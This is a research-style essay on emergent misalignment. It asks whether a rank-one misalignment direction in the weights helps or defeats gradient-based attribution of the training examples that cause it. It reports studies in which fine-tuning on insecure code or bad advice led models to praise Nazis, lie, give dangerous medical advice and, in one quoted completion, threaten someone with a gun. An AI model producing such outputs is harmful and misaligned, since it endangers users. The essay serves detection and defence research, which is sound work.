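# Whether a rank-one misalignment direction helps or defeats attribution from cheap gradient features

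## The two readings and the background they need

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model) on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code or bad advice. Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. For example, a developer might fine-tune a chat model on 6,000 coding exercises whose answers contain security holes, and find that the model then gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The developer could use attribution to estimate which of the 6,000 examples caused the harmful answers.

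The usual attribution tools compare gradients, which record how each example would change the model's weights. A large model's gradients are enormous, so people shrink them first. Whether the shrunken gradients can still be used to find the examples that caused misalignment depends on how the weights encode it. Some experiments suggest that a single direction in the weights can encode it, which supports two opposite conclusions. The examples may be easy to find because there is only one direction to measure, or the shrunken gradients may miss that direction because it is one among billions.

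### What happens to the model

Betley and coauthors published the insecure-code experiment in 2025. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the assistant in the experiment's training data always writes insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. Models trained on this data praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

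In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, training on 5,400 examples and holding back 600. One test prompt was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" when fine-tuned on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" when fine-tuned on insecure code.

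The comparison with secure code matters because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four models eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 before fine-tuning, 93.6 after secure code and 41.9 after insecure code. Qwen3-235B scored 93.1 before fine-tuning, 82.1 after secure code and 61.0 after insecure code, so about a third of its drop after insecure code came from fine-tuning itself.

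The effect is also inconsistent across models. Only two of the twelve open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used bad advice to produce broad misalignment in every model they tried, most of them under 10 billion parameters. This makes bad advice more practical for attribution studies.

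All 6,000 examples are insecure, so separating good examples from bad ones can't answer the developer's question. Attribution has something to find only if some insecure examples did more damage than others. Paulo and colleagues tested this for bad advice by removing different fifths of a dataset and retraining. The effect depended on which fifth they removed, so attribution has something to find at least for bad advice.

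### Weights, gradients and rank

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices. A matrix W with d rows and k columns multiplies a vector x of activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text) to produce Wx. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts the answer in it. The per-example gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to the model's weights. It has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with that weight.

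For a single matrix, the gradient G has the same shape as W and a simple structure:

G = Σₜ gₜ xₜᵀ

Here t runs over the tokens of the text, xₜ is the matrix's input at token t, and gₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. Each term is an outer product, a column vector times a row vector. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so each token contributes a rank-one term.

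Low rank is also the idea behind LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method that most of these experiments use. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W fixed and trained a small addition to it:

h = Wx + BAx

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank of the adapter. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. With r = 1, B is a single column b, A is a single row aᵀ, and the whole update to the matrix is b aᵀ. For any input x, the adapter adds the same vector b to the output, scaled by the number aᵀx. A rank-one adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers to train, instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for ordinary tasks on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

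A rank-one update can be enough for misalignment too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports the effect "down to single rank-1 adapters". The misalignment direction is the direction along which such a model moved when it became broadly misaligned. The term has two easily confused senses. It can mean the matrix b aᵀ in weight space, which has as many entries as W, or a vector such as b in activation space, which has only d entries. The first sense matters for comparisons with weight gradients, because those are also in weight space.

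### Scoring an example by its gradient

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define an attribution method as a function that gives every training example a number for its importance to some chosen output of the model. The gradient version of that number comes from looking at one training step. Write θ for all the weights together. A step of gradient descent on example z, with step size η, changes θ to θ − η∇L(z). To a first approximation, the loss on some other text z′ then changes by

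ΔL(z′) ≈ −η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

If the inner product on the right is positive, a step on z lowers the loss on z′, which means that the model becomes more likely to produce z′. So let z′ be a harmful answer. Its gradient is the target gradient, and the basic score of a training example is

score(z) = g_target · g_z

The highest-scoring examples are the suspected causes. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this score as TracIn and summed it over several saved versions of the model.

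A single harmful answer makes a poor target because its gradient also reflects its topic and wording. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had a second model grade them, and weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its grade and the average for that question. The gradients of harmful and harmless answers get opposite signs, so much of what the answers have in common, such as being in English, cancels.

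The choice of questions also matters. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. A developer who built the target from the standard questions alone would have had almost no harmful answers to trace.

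Two refinements of the score are common. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, noticed that short examples have larger gradients, so the plain inner product favours them. They used the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores length. Influence functions go further and put the inverse of a curvature matrix H (the second derivatives of the training loss) between the two gradients:

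influence(z) = g_targetᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

This estimates how the behaviour would change if the example counted for slightly more or less in a model trained to convergence. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers approximate it for large models.

All of these scores are predictions, and the direct way to test them is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain and measure the behaviour. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, call this computationally prohibitive for large models, which is true for pretraining data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes much less compute, and Paulo and colleagues retrained twelve times for every filtered dataset they tested. This makes emergent misalignment one of the better settings for testing whether gradient scores are accurate.

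### Why people shrink the gradients

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for one full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 32 GB, or four bytes per weight. At that rate, one gradient of a 1-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB. Storing gradients for the developer's 6,000 examples would take 24 TB, and storing them for a million examples would take 4 PB.

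With only one question to answer, the developer could compute each gradient, take its inner product with the target gradient, and keep only the score. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), offers this option, which needs no compression. But a second question means computing every gradient again, and Choe and colleagues estimate that one sweep over the data takes about as much compute as one pass of training. That is bearable for a small fine-tuning set. If the set is large or the team expects to ask many questions, it makes more sense to process the data once and store a compressed version of each gradient.

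A gradient feature is a small vector computed from a per-example gradient and stored in its place. There are three common ways to save compute or storage.

- **Random projection.** Multiply the long gradient by a fixed random matrix with m rows and keep the m results. Park and colleagues built TRAK on this.
- **Adapter weights only.** Take the gradient with respect to A and B and ignore the frozen weights. For Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues report, this leaves a vector less than 2% of the size of the model.
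- **A few layers only.** Garima and colleagues used just the last layer in several of their experiments.

People combine these methods. Xia and colleagues took adapter gradients and projected them to 8,192 numbers. At four bytes per number, each example takes 33 kilobytes for each saved version of the model, so a million examples take 33 GB per version. Loading time is a reason to make the features even smaller. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed queries against 233,000 stored gradients and found that a standard projection method spent 96% of its time loading them from disk. But they also found that longer features gave better attribution.

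Work on emergent misalignment already relies on these shortcuts. Paulo and colleagues computed gradients for adapter weights only, and for their gradient-similarity scores they also projected each module's gradient with a 256-dimensional random matrix. If the resulting features miss the misalignment direction, some existing evidence about which examples cause misalignment came from a method that could not detect the main cause.

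### Two arguments from one finding

The hopeful reading goes from "one direction suffices to cause it" to "one number per example suffices to trace it". Written out, it runs:

1. A rank-one adapter is enough to make a model broadly misaligned.
2. So becoming misaligned is a matter of moving along one direction in weight space, b aᵀ.
3. A training example contributes to the misalignment to the extent that its gradient pushes the weights along that direction.
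4. So one number per example is enough to find the examples responsible.

The number is the example's coordinate along the direction, which is the inner product of its gradient G with b aᵀ, or bᵀGa. A negative value marks a push towards misalignment, because training moves the weights against the gradient. If the argument holds, the developer's 24 terabytes become 24 kilobytes for one adapter. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) already scores examples with a single inner product, though against a direction in activation space.

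The weak point is the inference that because one direction is enough to misalign a model, ordinary fine-tuning also uses that direction. A rank-one adapter can change the matrix only along b aᵀ. An ordinary run, with a higher rank and adapters in every layer, may become misaligned through changes in several directions at once, and the coordinate along b aᵀ may then measure one that contributed little. So the premise to test is that misalignment in ordinary runs follows the direction that rank-one runs find. The claim about individual examples needs a separate test, because if all 6,000 examples push equally hard along b aᵀ, the coordinate cannot rank them even if it measures the right direction.

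The sceptical reading starts from the same finding and goes from "one direction among billions" to "a restricted view may not contain it":

1. Weight space has as many dimensions as the model has weights, and the misalignment direction is one line in it.
2. A gradient feature keeps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, or covers only some of the weights.
3. Whoever designed the feature did so without knowing the direction.
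4. So the feature may hold little or nothing of an example's coordinate along it, and the ranking will reflect other things, such as shared topic or style.

The counting is right, but it doesn't prove that the coordinate is lost, and this needs to be tested separately for each way of shrinking the gradient. Each number in a random projection mixes all the weights, so no direction is dropped by design, but it is unclear how much noise the mixing adds. Leaving out a layer completely removes every direction inside that layer. What adapter gradients contain depends on the current values of A and B.

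Both arguments could also be right, if misalignment runs along one direction that the standard features miss. It would then make sense to find that direction first and project each full gradient onto it once. They could both be wrong if misalignment is spread over many directions. A single coordinate would not trace it, but an ordinary gradient feature might still work well because it doesn't depend on capturing any one direction.

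## What rank-one fine-tuning shows about misalignment, and how far it generalises

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and coauthors found that a single rank-one adapter can make a model broadly misaligned. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports that they produced the misalignment by fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial and extreme-sports advice, and that an adapter on one layer was enough.

It is easy to compress this into "misalignment is a single direction", which mixes up three claims:

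- One direction can be enough to make a model broadly misaligned.
- Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves a model along that direction too.
- Models that become misaligned on different data all move along the same direction.

There is strong evidence that a single direction can be enough to misalign a model. Whether ordinary fine-tuning follows such a direction depends on the model and the data, and most of the evidence is against a direction that all misaligned models share. The hopeful reading doesn't depend on a shared direction, but one would be useful because a developer could find it once and reuse it.

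### One adapter is enough

Epifano reran the recipe on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. The training data mixed 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with the same number of harmless, ordinary chats, and training updated only one rank-one adapter in layer 24. Epifano asked each trained model 56 questions, 20 times each. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. In three runs, 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

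A transformer's layers all read from and add to one running vector of activations, the residual stream. This adapter is on a layer's down-projection, a matrix whose output goes straight into that stream, so the adapter adds a multiple of its fixed vector b, which has 5,120 entries in this model. The fine-tuned model differs from the original only in how much of b it adds at this layer, halfway through the network, and the later layers turn that difference into harmful answers on many topics. Knowing the direction b aᵀ in weight space therefore also gives the direction b in activation space, which is not true of larger updates.

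The rank-one result is interesting because the direction is so simple, a single outer product in a single matrix. Every misaligned model has trivially moved along one direction, since any training run moves the weights from one point to another. The rank-one update isn't necessarily small, because these runs multiplied b aᵀ by a scale factor of 512.

Adding a direction to a model's activations, with no training, also causes misalignment, but only weakly. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) subtracted a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. They added this vector to the activations of another version of the model, which shared only its pretraining with the first. On average, 2.83% of the answers were then misaligned, compared with about 1.1% with a random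 vector of the same length. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight test questions.

### Three rounds of training in a row

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They trained the same 14B model in three phases, on financial advice that was bad, then good, then bad, or the reverse. The good and bad advice answered the same 6,000 questions. Some runs used a single rank-one adapter with a scale setting of 256, and others used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. During each phase, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge them.

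Bad advice made the model misaligned in both set-ups. In the runs that started with bad advice, about 40 good examples then cut the misalignment rate sharply, and a second, final round of bad advice didn't raise it again. This apparent immunity was largely an artefact of the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

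They also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, because Turner and coauthors had reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They measured the cosine of the angle between vₜ₋₅ − vₜ and vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, where vₜ is one of the adapter's vectors at step t. Motion in a straight line gives −1, and a complete reversal gives +1. In the rank-one run, the cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't line up with the misalignment scores. In the later phases, the cosine oscillated without a comparable spike, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

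Rao and colleagues conclude that existing demonstrations may overestimate how robust emergent misalignment is. That seems right for claims about recovery and sudden transitions. Their rank-one runs still became misaligned, so the conclusion doesn't weaken the claim that one direction can be enough to misalign a model. A developer could conveniently read off that direction if the adapter turned towards misalignment at a recognisable moment, but these runs had no such moment.

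### Why ordinary training might go the same way

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in other ways. In their 2026 conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and coauthors examined why this doesn't happen. According to Epifano's summary, training reached this narrow solution only with an added penalty for changing the model's output probabilities (a KL penalty), and the broadly misaligned solution was more stable and more efficient. Drake and Eberstadt summarise the argument as saying that the broad solution has the lower loss. If that is right, gradient descent should tend towards broad misalignment whatever the rank of the update.

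Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, including cyclic ones that repeatedly raise the rate and might push the weights from one solution to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment on other questions. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers. In most cases, a lower training loss went with more misalignment. This fits the stability argument, although the schedules may have been too similar to reach a different solution.

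Drake and Eberstadt measured this more directly by shifting the 32B model's activations along the misalignment direction and recording how the training loss changed. The slope for insecure code was −0.52, compared with about zero along a random direction, so moving along the misalignment direction makes insecure code easier to predict. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep. Training on harmless examples therefore probably moves the model along the direction too, which would make an example's coordinate a less reliable sign of harm than hoped.

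### What changes as the rank goes up

If broad misalignment is the easier solution, it should still appear when the adapter is larger. Drake and Eberstadt tested this on Qwen2.5-32B with the 6,000 insecure-code examples. They trained adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on every linear layer, so even the rank-one run had a separate outer product for each of several hundred matrices. They compared these adapters with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. For each rank, they sampled 800 answers to the eight standard questions.

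| Update | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Cosine with misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | – |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% | at most 1.6% | −0.10 |

The table includes a prose column because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, and models trained at higher ranks do this more. The last column gives the cosine between the misalignment direction in activation space and the average change in activations that fine-tuning caused. A random direction has a cosine of about zero with that change.

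Misalignment and movement along the direction both decrease as the rank rises, and under full fine-tuning the model moves the opposite way. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to strengthen a direction that the model already has and that happens to help with insecure code. They argue that a full update has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill. To check whether the full update contained a shift towards misalignment that other components cancelled, they kept only its largest components. The cosine was −0.12 with one component and −0.08 with 32, so they found no such shift.

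The pattern also appears in the weights. Updates from adapters trained on insecure code were 3.7 times more concentrated on the misalignment direction than expected by chance. The figure was 1.7 for adapters trained on secure code and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code.

These overlaps are small. A cosine of 0.17 means the direction accounts for about 3% of the squared length of the change in activations (0.17² ≈ 0.03). The overlap expected by chance is tiny for one direction among thousands, so 3.7 times chance still leaves most of the weight update in other directions. Even in the rank-one run, the best case, the direction accounts for only a small part of the model's change.

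The comparison across ranks also rests on one run per rank. Drake and Eberstadt's other rank-32 runs gave about 3.4%, not 5.1%, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The contrast between adapters and full fine-tuning is firmer, because it held over four runs of each. Full fine-tuning on secure code produced nearly the same negative cosine as insecure code did, so the effect isn't specific to insecure code. When they repeated the comparison on the 7B and 14B versions of the model, misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every rank, with no peak at rank one.

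*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average misalignment across three datasets rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning on two other harmful datasets gave rates of 17% to 37%. These levels aren't comparable with Drake and Eberstadt's because the two teams used different judges and divided by different totals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports from earlier work that re-scoring identical outputs with another judge or threshold changes the measured rate substantially. But these scoring differences can't explain why the trends run in opposite directions.

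The data probably explains some of it, because the three datasets in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison included bad medical advice, which misaligns models more readily than insecure code does. The finding that misalignment falls with rank has so far come from only one 32B model and one dataset.

Nghiem and colleagues also found that adapters and full fine-tuning moved activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91 on the harmful datasets. This is weaker evidence than it appears that ordinary training follows the low-rank direction, because the researchers described each model's movement with only seven numbers, one for each of seven traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A high cosine is much more likely to arise by chance in seven dimensions than in thousands. In two of the four models, training on school mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the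 same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Some of the shared direction must therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning.

### A fully fine-tuned model that is misaligned

Full fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no misalignment in the 32B model, so there was almost nothing for attribution to trace. A fairer test of the hopeful reading needs a fully fine-tuned model that does give harmful answers. Drake and Eberstadt produced one by fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice instead. About 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning on good medical advice.

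They then removed this model's own misalignment direction from its activations in a band of layers. Misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the direction from every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent. The direction therefore has a large effect on this model's misalignment, though roughly half of the misalignment remained after the band-only removal, which is the cleaner test.

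The weight update is more spread out. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only its largest components, misalignment rose steadily with the number kept and levelled off near the rate for the full update. The share of the update along the misalignment direction was 2.4 times chance, compared with 2.0 times for an unrelated sentiment direction. The misalignment direction therefore barely stood out in the weights, which is a problem for attribution from weight gradients. It stood out much more clearly in activations.

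They also tried to prevent misalignment by steering a 7B model's activations away from the misalignment direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Misalignment instead roughly doubled, from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs. Steering with random vectors gave 15.5% to 19.4%. Gradient descent probably adjusts the weights during training to restore what the steering removes, and the adjustment remains when the steering stops. If so, the result is evidence that training on bad medical advice does use the direction.

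They also steered a 7B model towards the direction while fine-tuning it on insecure code, and got no more misalignment than with random vectors. They conclude that a direction can produce misalignment when added to a finished model without being enough to install it during training. But the same result would also follow from the compensation account, in which gradient descent builds less of the direction into the weights because steering already supplies it. The experiment is also weak evidence because 7B models hardly became misaligned on insecure code in any of their runs.

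*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests whether misalignment requires a particular subspace of the activations, as distinct from the weights. Nadaf used four dimensions instead of one, and found them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf ran the model twice on identical text, with system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and collected the differences in activations. Adding this subspace to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked that learning as a whole and not just its generalisation.

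Nadaf then applied the same projection to the weight gradients, so that training steps had no component along the subspace. Misalignment stayed at about 27%. Misalignment therefore depended on the subspace in the activations but not in the weight updates. This is possible because a weight update can change the activations along another direction, which later layers convert into the misaligned one.

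This is probably the most damaging result for the hopeful reading, because it suggests that an example can contribute to misalignment even when its gradient has no component along a known misalignment direction. But it comes from one model, and Nadaf's subspace came from activations. A weight-space direction b aᵀ from a trained rank-one adapter also specifies which inputs trigger the change, so it might capture more of the gradients' effect. A useful test would be to remove the component along b aᵀ from the gradients of an ordinary run and see whether misalignment still appears.

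### Whether misaligned models share a direction

How similar two models' misalignment directions appear depends heavily on the measure used. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and extracted a misalignment direction from each. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.80. But activations vary far more along some directions than others, and any two vectors that lean towards the high-variance directions will look alike. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the cosine was about 0.31, so the two directions do share something, but much less than one would infer from the raw cosine.

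Drake and Eberstadt also compared directions from four datasets after whitening. The largest cosine was 0.27, between insecure code and bad medical advice, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening reduced the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Directions from repeated runs on the same insecure code agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, so noise in the estimates doesn't fully explain the low cosines between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that misalignment occupies a partly shared subspace, in which each dataset has a largely separate direction.

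Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a raw cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a raw cosine of −0.04. Format alone explains part of this gap. When they rewrote the medical advice as code-completion exercises and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the one from the original advice.

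The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from similar datasets. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3B model separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed the activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three datasets. Restoring each model's top five heads to their original behaviour cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial advice and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports advice. The mechanisms do overlap, but all three datasets consist of harmful advice in a conversational format, the final test used only nine prompts, and the answers that defined the directions all came from the medical model.

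Models trained on similar kinds of bad advice therefore seem to have much in common, and the similarity seems to end somewhere between advice and code. The studies disagree about where. Drake and Eberstadt found their strongest overlap between medical advice and insecure code, but Li, Dai and colleagues found none for that pair. The studies used different models and different measures of similarity, and either could explain the disagreement.

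A developer should take the direction from the model under investigation, because removing one taken from another model can increase misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues reduced the medical model's misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30% by removing its own direction from its activations. Misalignment rose to 15.28% when they instead removed the insecure-code model's direction from those activations.

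## Scoring training examples against a direction that is already known

Suppose the developer already knows the misalignment direction. They trained a rank-one adapter on their 6,000 insecure coding examples, the model became broadly misaligned, and they read b and a off the adapter. They now want to know which examples pushed the model in that direction. This is the best case for the view that a rank-one direction helps attribution, because a score designed for one direction can't miss it.

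### The coordinate, token by token

Substituting the token-by-token form of the gradient, G = Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ, into the coordinate bᵀGa gives

bᵀGa = Σₜ (b · gₜ)(a · xₜ)

xₜ is the matrix's input at token t, and gₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. Each token contributes a product of two numbers. The output factor, b · gₜ, is negative if adding a little of b to the matrix's output would lower the loss on the example. The input factor, a · xₜ, is how much of b the adapter adds at that token. If it is negative, the adapter subtracts b.

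For example, let b = (1, 0) and a = (0.6, 0.8), and take an example with two tokens:

| Token | xₜ | gₜ | a · xₜ | b · gₜ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | (−0.3, 0.4) | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The coordinate is −0.7. A training step subtracts ηG from the matrix, so this example moves the matrix by 0.7η towards misalignment. Token 2 reduces this movement because more of b would help there, but the adapter subtracts b.

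If the developer trains with plain gradient descent and records each example's coordinate at the step that uses it, the coordinates multiplied by −η add up to exactly the distance the matrix moved along b aᵀ. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps, so for them the sum is only approximate. It is uncertain whether this movement caused the harmful answers.

The developer doesn't even need a gradient. The coordinate is also the rate at which the loss changes as the adapter is switched on:

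L(W + s b aᵀ) ≈ L(W) + s bᵀGa

So scoring an example takes only two forward passes, one with the original model and one with a scaled-down copy of the adapter added. Drake and Eberstadt's loss slopes were the activation-space version of this measurement, and their result for secure code suggests that harmless examples can have large coordinates too.

### What the rest of the gradient contains

When b, a and G are each scaled to length one, a coordinate of size 0.1 means that the misalignment direction accounts for 1% of the gradient's squared length (0.1² = 0.01). A random direction in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically gives a coordinate of about 0.0002, so 0.1 is far above chance. But the remaining 99% of the squared length reflects other things, such as the example's topic, format and language.

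Scoring training examples against a known direction could work better than comparing full gradients. Suppose a training example and a target both have a coordinate of −0.1 along the misalignment direction. That direction then contributes 0.01 to the inner product of their gradients. If the rest of the two gradients have a cosine of only 0.05, perhaps because both texts are short English paragraphs, they contribute about 0.05, five times as much. A ranking by the full inner product would then mostly reflect style. Contrasting harmful with harmless answers, as Paulo and colleagues did, cancels some of the effect of style, but only the part that both kinds of answer share.

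The disadvantage is that the coordinate ignores any misalignment that runs through the other 99%.

### From influence functions to a single inner product

A direction can also come from activations. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and coauthors introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space that represent character traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They extracted the vectors by running a model with contrasting prompts. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they proposed projecting training data onto these vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues showed how this screening method relates to influence functions, and the same algebra relates it to the coordinate.

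An ordinary influence function traces one particular answer, so it can pick up the wrong features of that answer. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The training examples that influence functions ranked highest had to do with legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, their alternative, traces how strongly a text x′ activates a chosen vector v at some layer. Write h(x′) for the layer's activations and f(x′) = v · h(x′). The gradient of f then replaces the target gradient:

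influence(z) = ∇f(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With x′ chosen from the same model's answers, this method ranked examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

To simplify the formula, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activations h(x) with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, ∇f(x′) = J(x′)ᵀv. For weights up to the chosen layer, ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀ∇ₕL(z), where ∇ₕL is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations. Later weights don't affect h, so they drop out once H is replaced with the identity matrix. That leaves

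score(z) = vᵀM∇ₕL(z), where M = J(x′)J(z)ᵀ

Replacing M with the identity as well gives

score(z) = vᵀ∇ₕL(z)

For a single linear layer, it is easy to see what this second replacement loses. Taking one token from each text, M is the identity multiplied by x′ · x, the inner product of the layer's inputs. The score with M included is therefore (v · g)(x′ · x), which is the coordinate along v x′ᵀ. The vector v has taken the place of b, and the input from the test text has taken the place of a. Setting M to the identity holds the input factor at 1 for every token:

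vᵀ∇ₕL(z) = Σₜ (v · gₜ) × 1

In the two-token example with v = b, the simplified score is −0.8, close to the true coordinate of −0.7. But if b · g₂ were −1.5, the simplified score would be −2.0 while the true coordinate would be +0.5, a push away from misalignment. Dropping the input factor is safe if the factor is similar for most tokens, but can reverse the score's sign if the factor's sign varies.

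Kowal and colleagues next removed the need for a backward pass. They replaced the gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer y and those on the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt x:

projection difference = v · [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)]

The reasoning is that training moves the model from y′ towards y. This step is a heuristic, and the sign flips because the loss gradient points away from the training answer, so high positive scores now mark the suspects. The vector filter is cheaper still and leaves out y′:

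vector filter = v · h(x, y)

It can't distinguish an answer that would change the model from one that the model would have given anyway.

| Method | Work for each example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient, compared with the gradient of harmful answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient, compared with the gradient of v · h | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activations on two answers, one of which the model must write | 142 |
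| Vector filter | Activations on the training answer | 57 |

The times exclude computing the curvature matrix, which the two gradient methods also need. The exact coordinate bᵀGa requires two forward passes, so it should take about twice as long as the vector filter.

### Retraining without the suspects

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets that covered political opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics problems. Half the answers in each dataset were sound and half were flawed. After fine-tuning, they ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. A judge model then scored the retrained models' answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

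For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The vector filter and projection difference, which take little compute, beat influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets. On the mathematics dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

For sycophancy in Qwen, Concept Influence and projection difference beat influence functions on every dataset, and projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. For both traits in Llama, influence functions did worse than the methods that use v, although insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama.

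The failure on mathematics matters most for emergent misalignment. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen and coauthors found that training a model on invalid solutions makes it more evil, even though a wrong sum doesn't look evil. The vector filter measures what an example contains, whereas attribution is about what training on the example does. These can be very different in emergent misalignment. For example, training on insecure code can lead a model to praise Nazis even though the code contains no such praise.

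The three methods that use v agreed more with one another than the two low-compute ones did with influence functions. This suggests that the choice of target affects the ranking at least as much as the approximations do.

These tests are easier than the developer's problem because half of each dataset is harmless. A method can do well by recognising flawed answers, even if it ranks the flawed answers badly. Kowal and colleagues found that training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full mixture, but nearly any selection containing only flawed examples might do that.

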